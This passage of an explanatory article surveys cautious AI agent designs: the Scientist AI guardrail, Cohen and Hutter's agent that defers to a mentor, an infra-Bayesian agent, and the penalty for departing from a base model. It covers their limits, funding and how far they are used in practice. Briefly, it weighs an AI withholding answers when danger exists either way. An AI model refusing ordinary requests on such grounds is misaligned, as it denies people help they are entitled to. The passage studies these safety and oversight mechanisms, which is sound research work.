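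The guardrail in Scientist AI partly avoids this mistake by comparing the risk of answering with the risk of not answering, so it doesn't withhold an answer merely because the situation is dangerous either way. But with a single posterior, it relies on the Predictor having given each theory about the right weight.

Deferring to a person can also go badly. The person may be asleep, overworked or wrong, and in an emergency the delay alone may cause harm. Cohen and Hutter's agent never applies its worst-case test to asking the mentor. When every policy has a worst-case value of zero, the agent asks automatically, even if the model that produced the zero predicts that asking won't help. Their proof assumes that real rewards are always above zero, so such a model soon makes a false prediction, and the agent can ask for this reason only finitely many times. The safety guarantee doesn't cover the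 mentor's own actions, so how much it reassures depends on how trustworthy the mentor is.

### Use in practice

These papers contain proofs, proposals and small experiments. None reports a deployed system that chooses its actions by such a rule, though a company could be using a similar one without having published it. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is tractable only when its list of models is very simple. Bengio and colleagues tested their 2024 guardrail only on the exploding bandit. In the 2026 design, the step that separates facts from people's claims exists only as a set of requirements. The infra-Bayesian agent handles single-step decisions with a few possible outcomes, and Aryal and colleagues note that its regret still grows in proportion to time.

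Kairos and the research programme SPAR funded the infra-Bayesian experiments, and the Future of Humanity Institute and the Australian Research Council supported Cohen and Hutter's work. Ten of the 16 people who wrote the 2026 paper on Scientist AI are at LawZero, an AI safety organisation. The penalty for departing from a base model is much more widely used than these approaches. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2024 that all the leading language models used it, although their results suggest that it becomes less reliable in unfamiliar situations.
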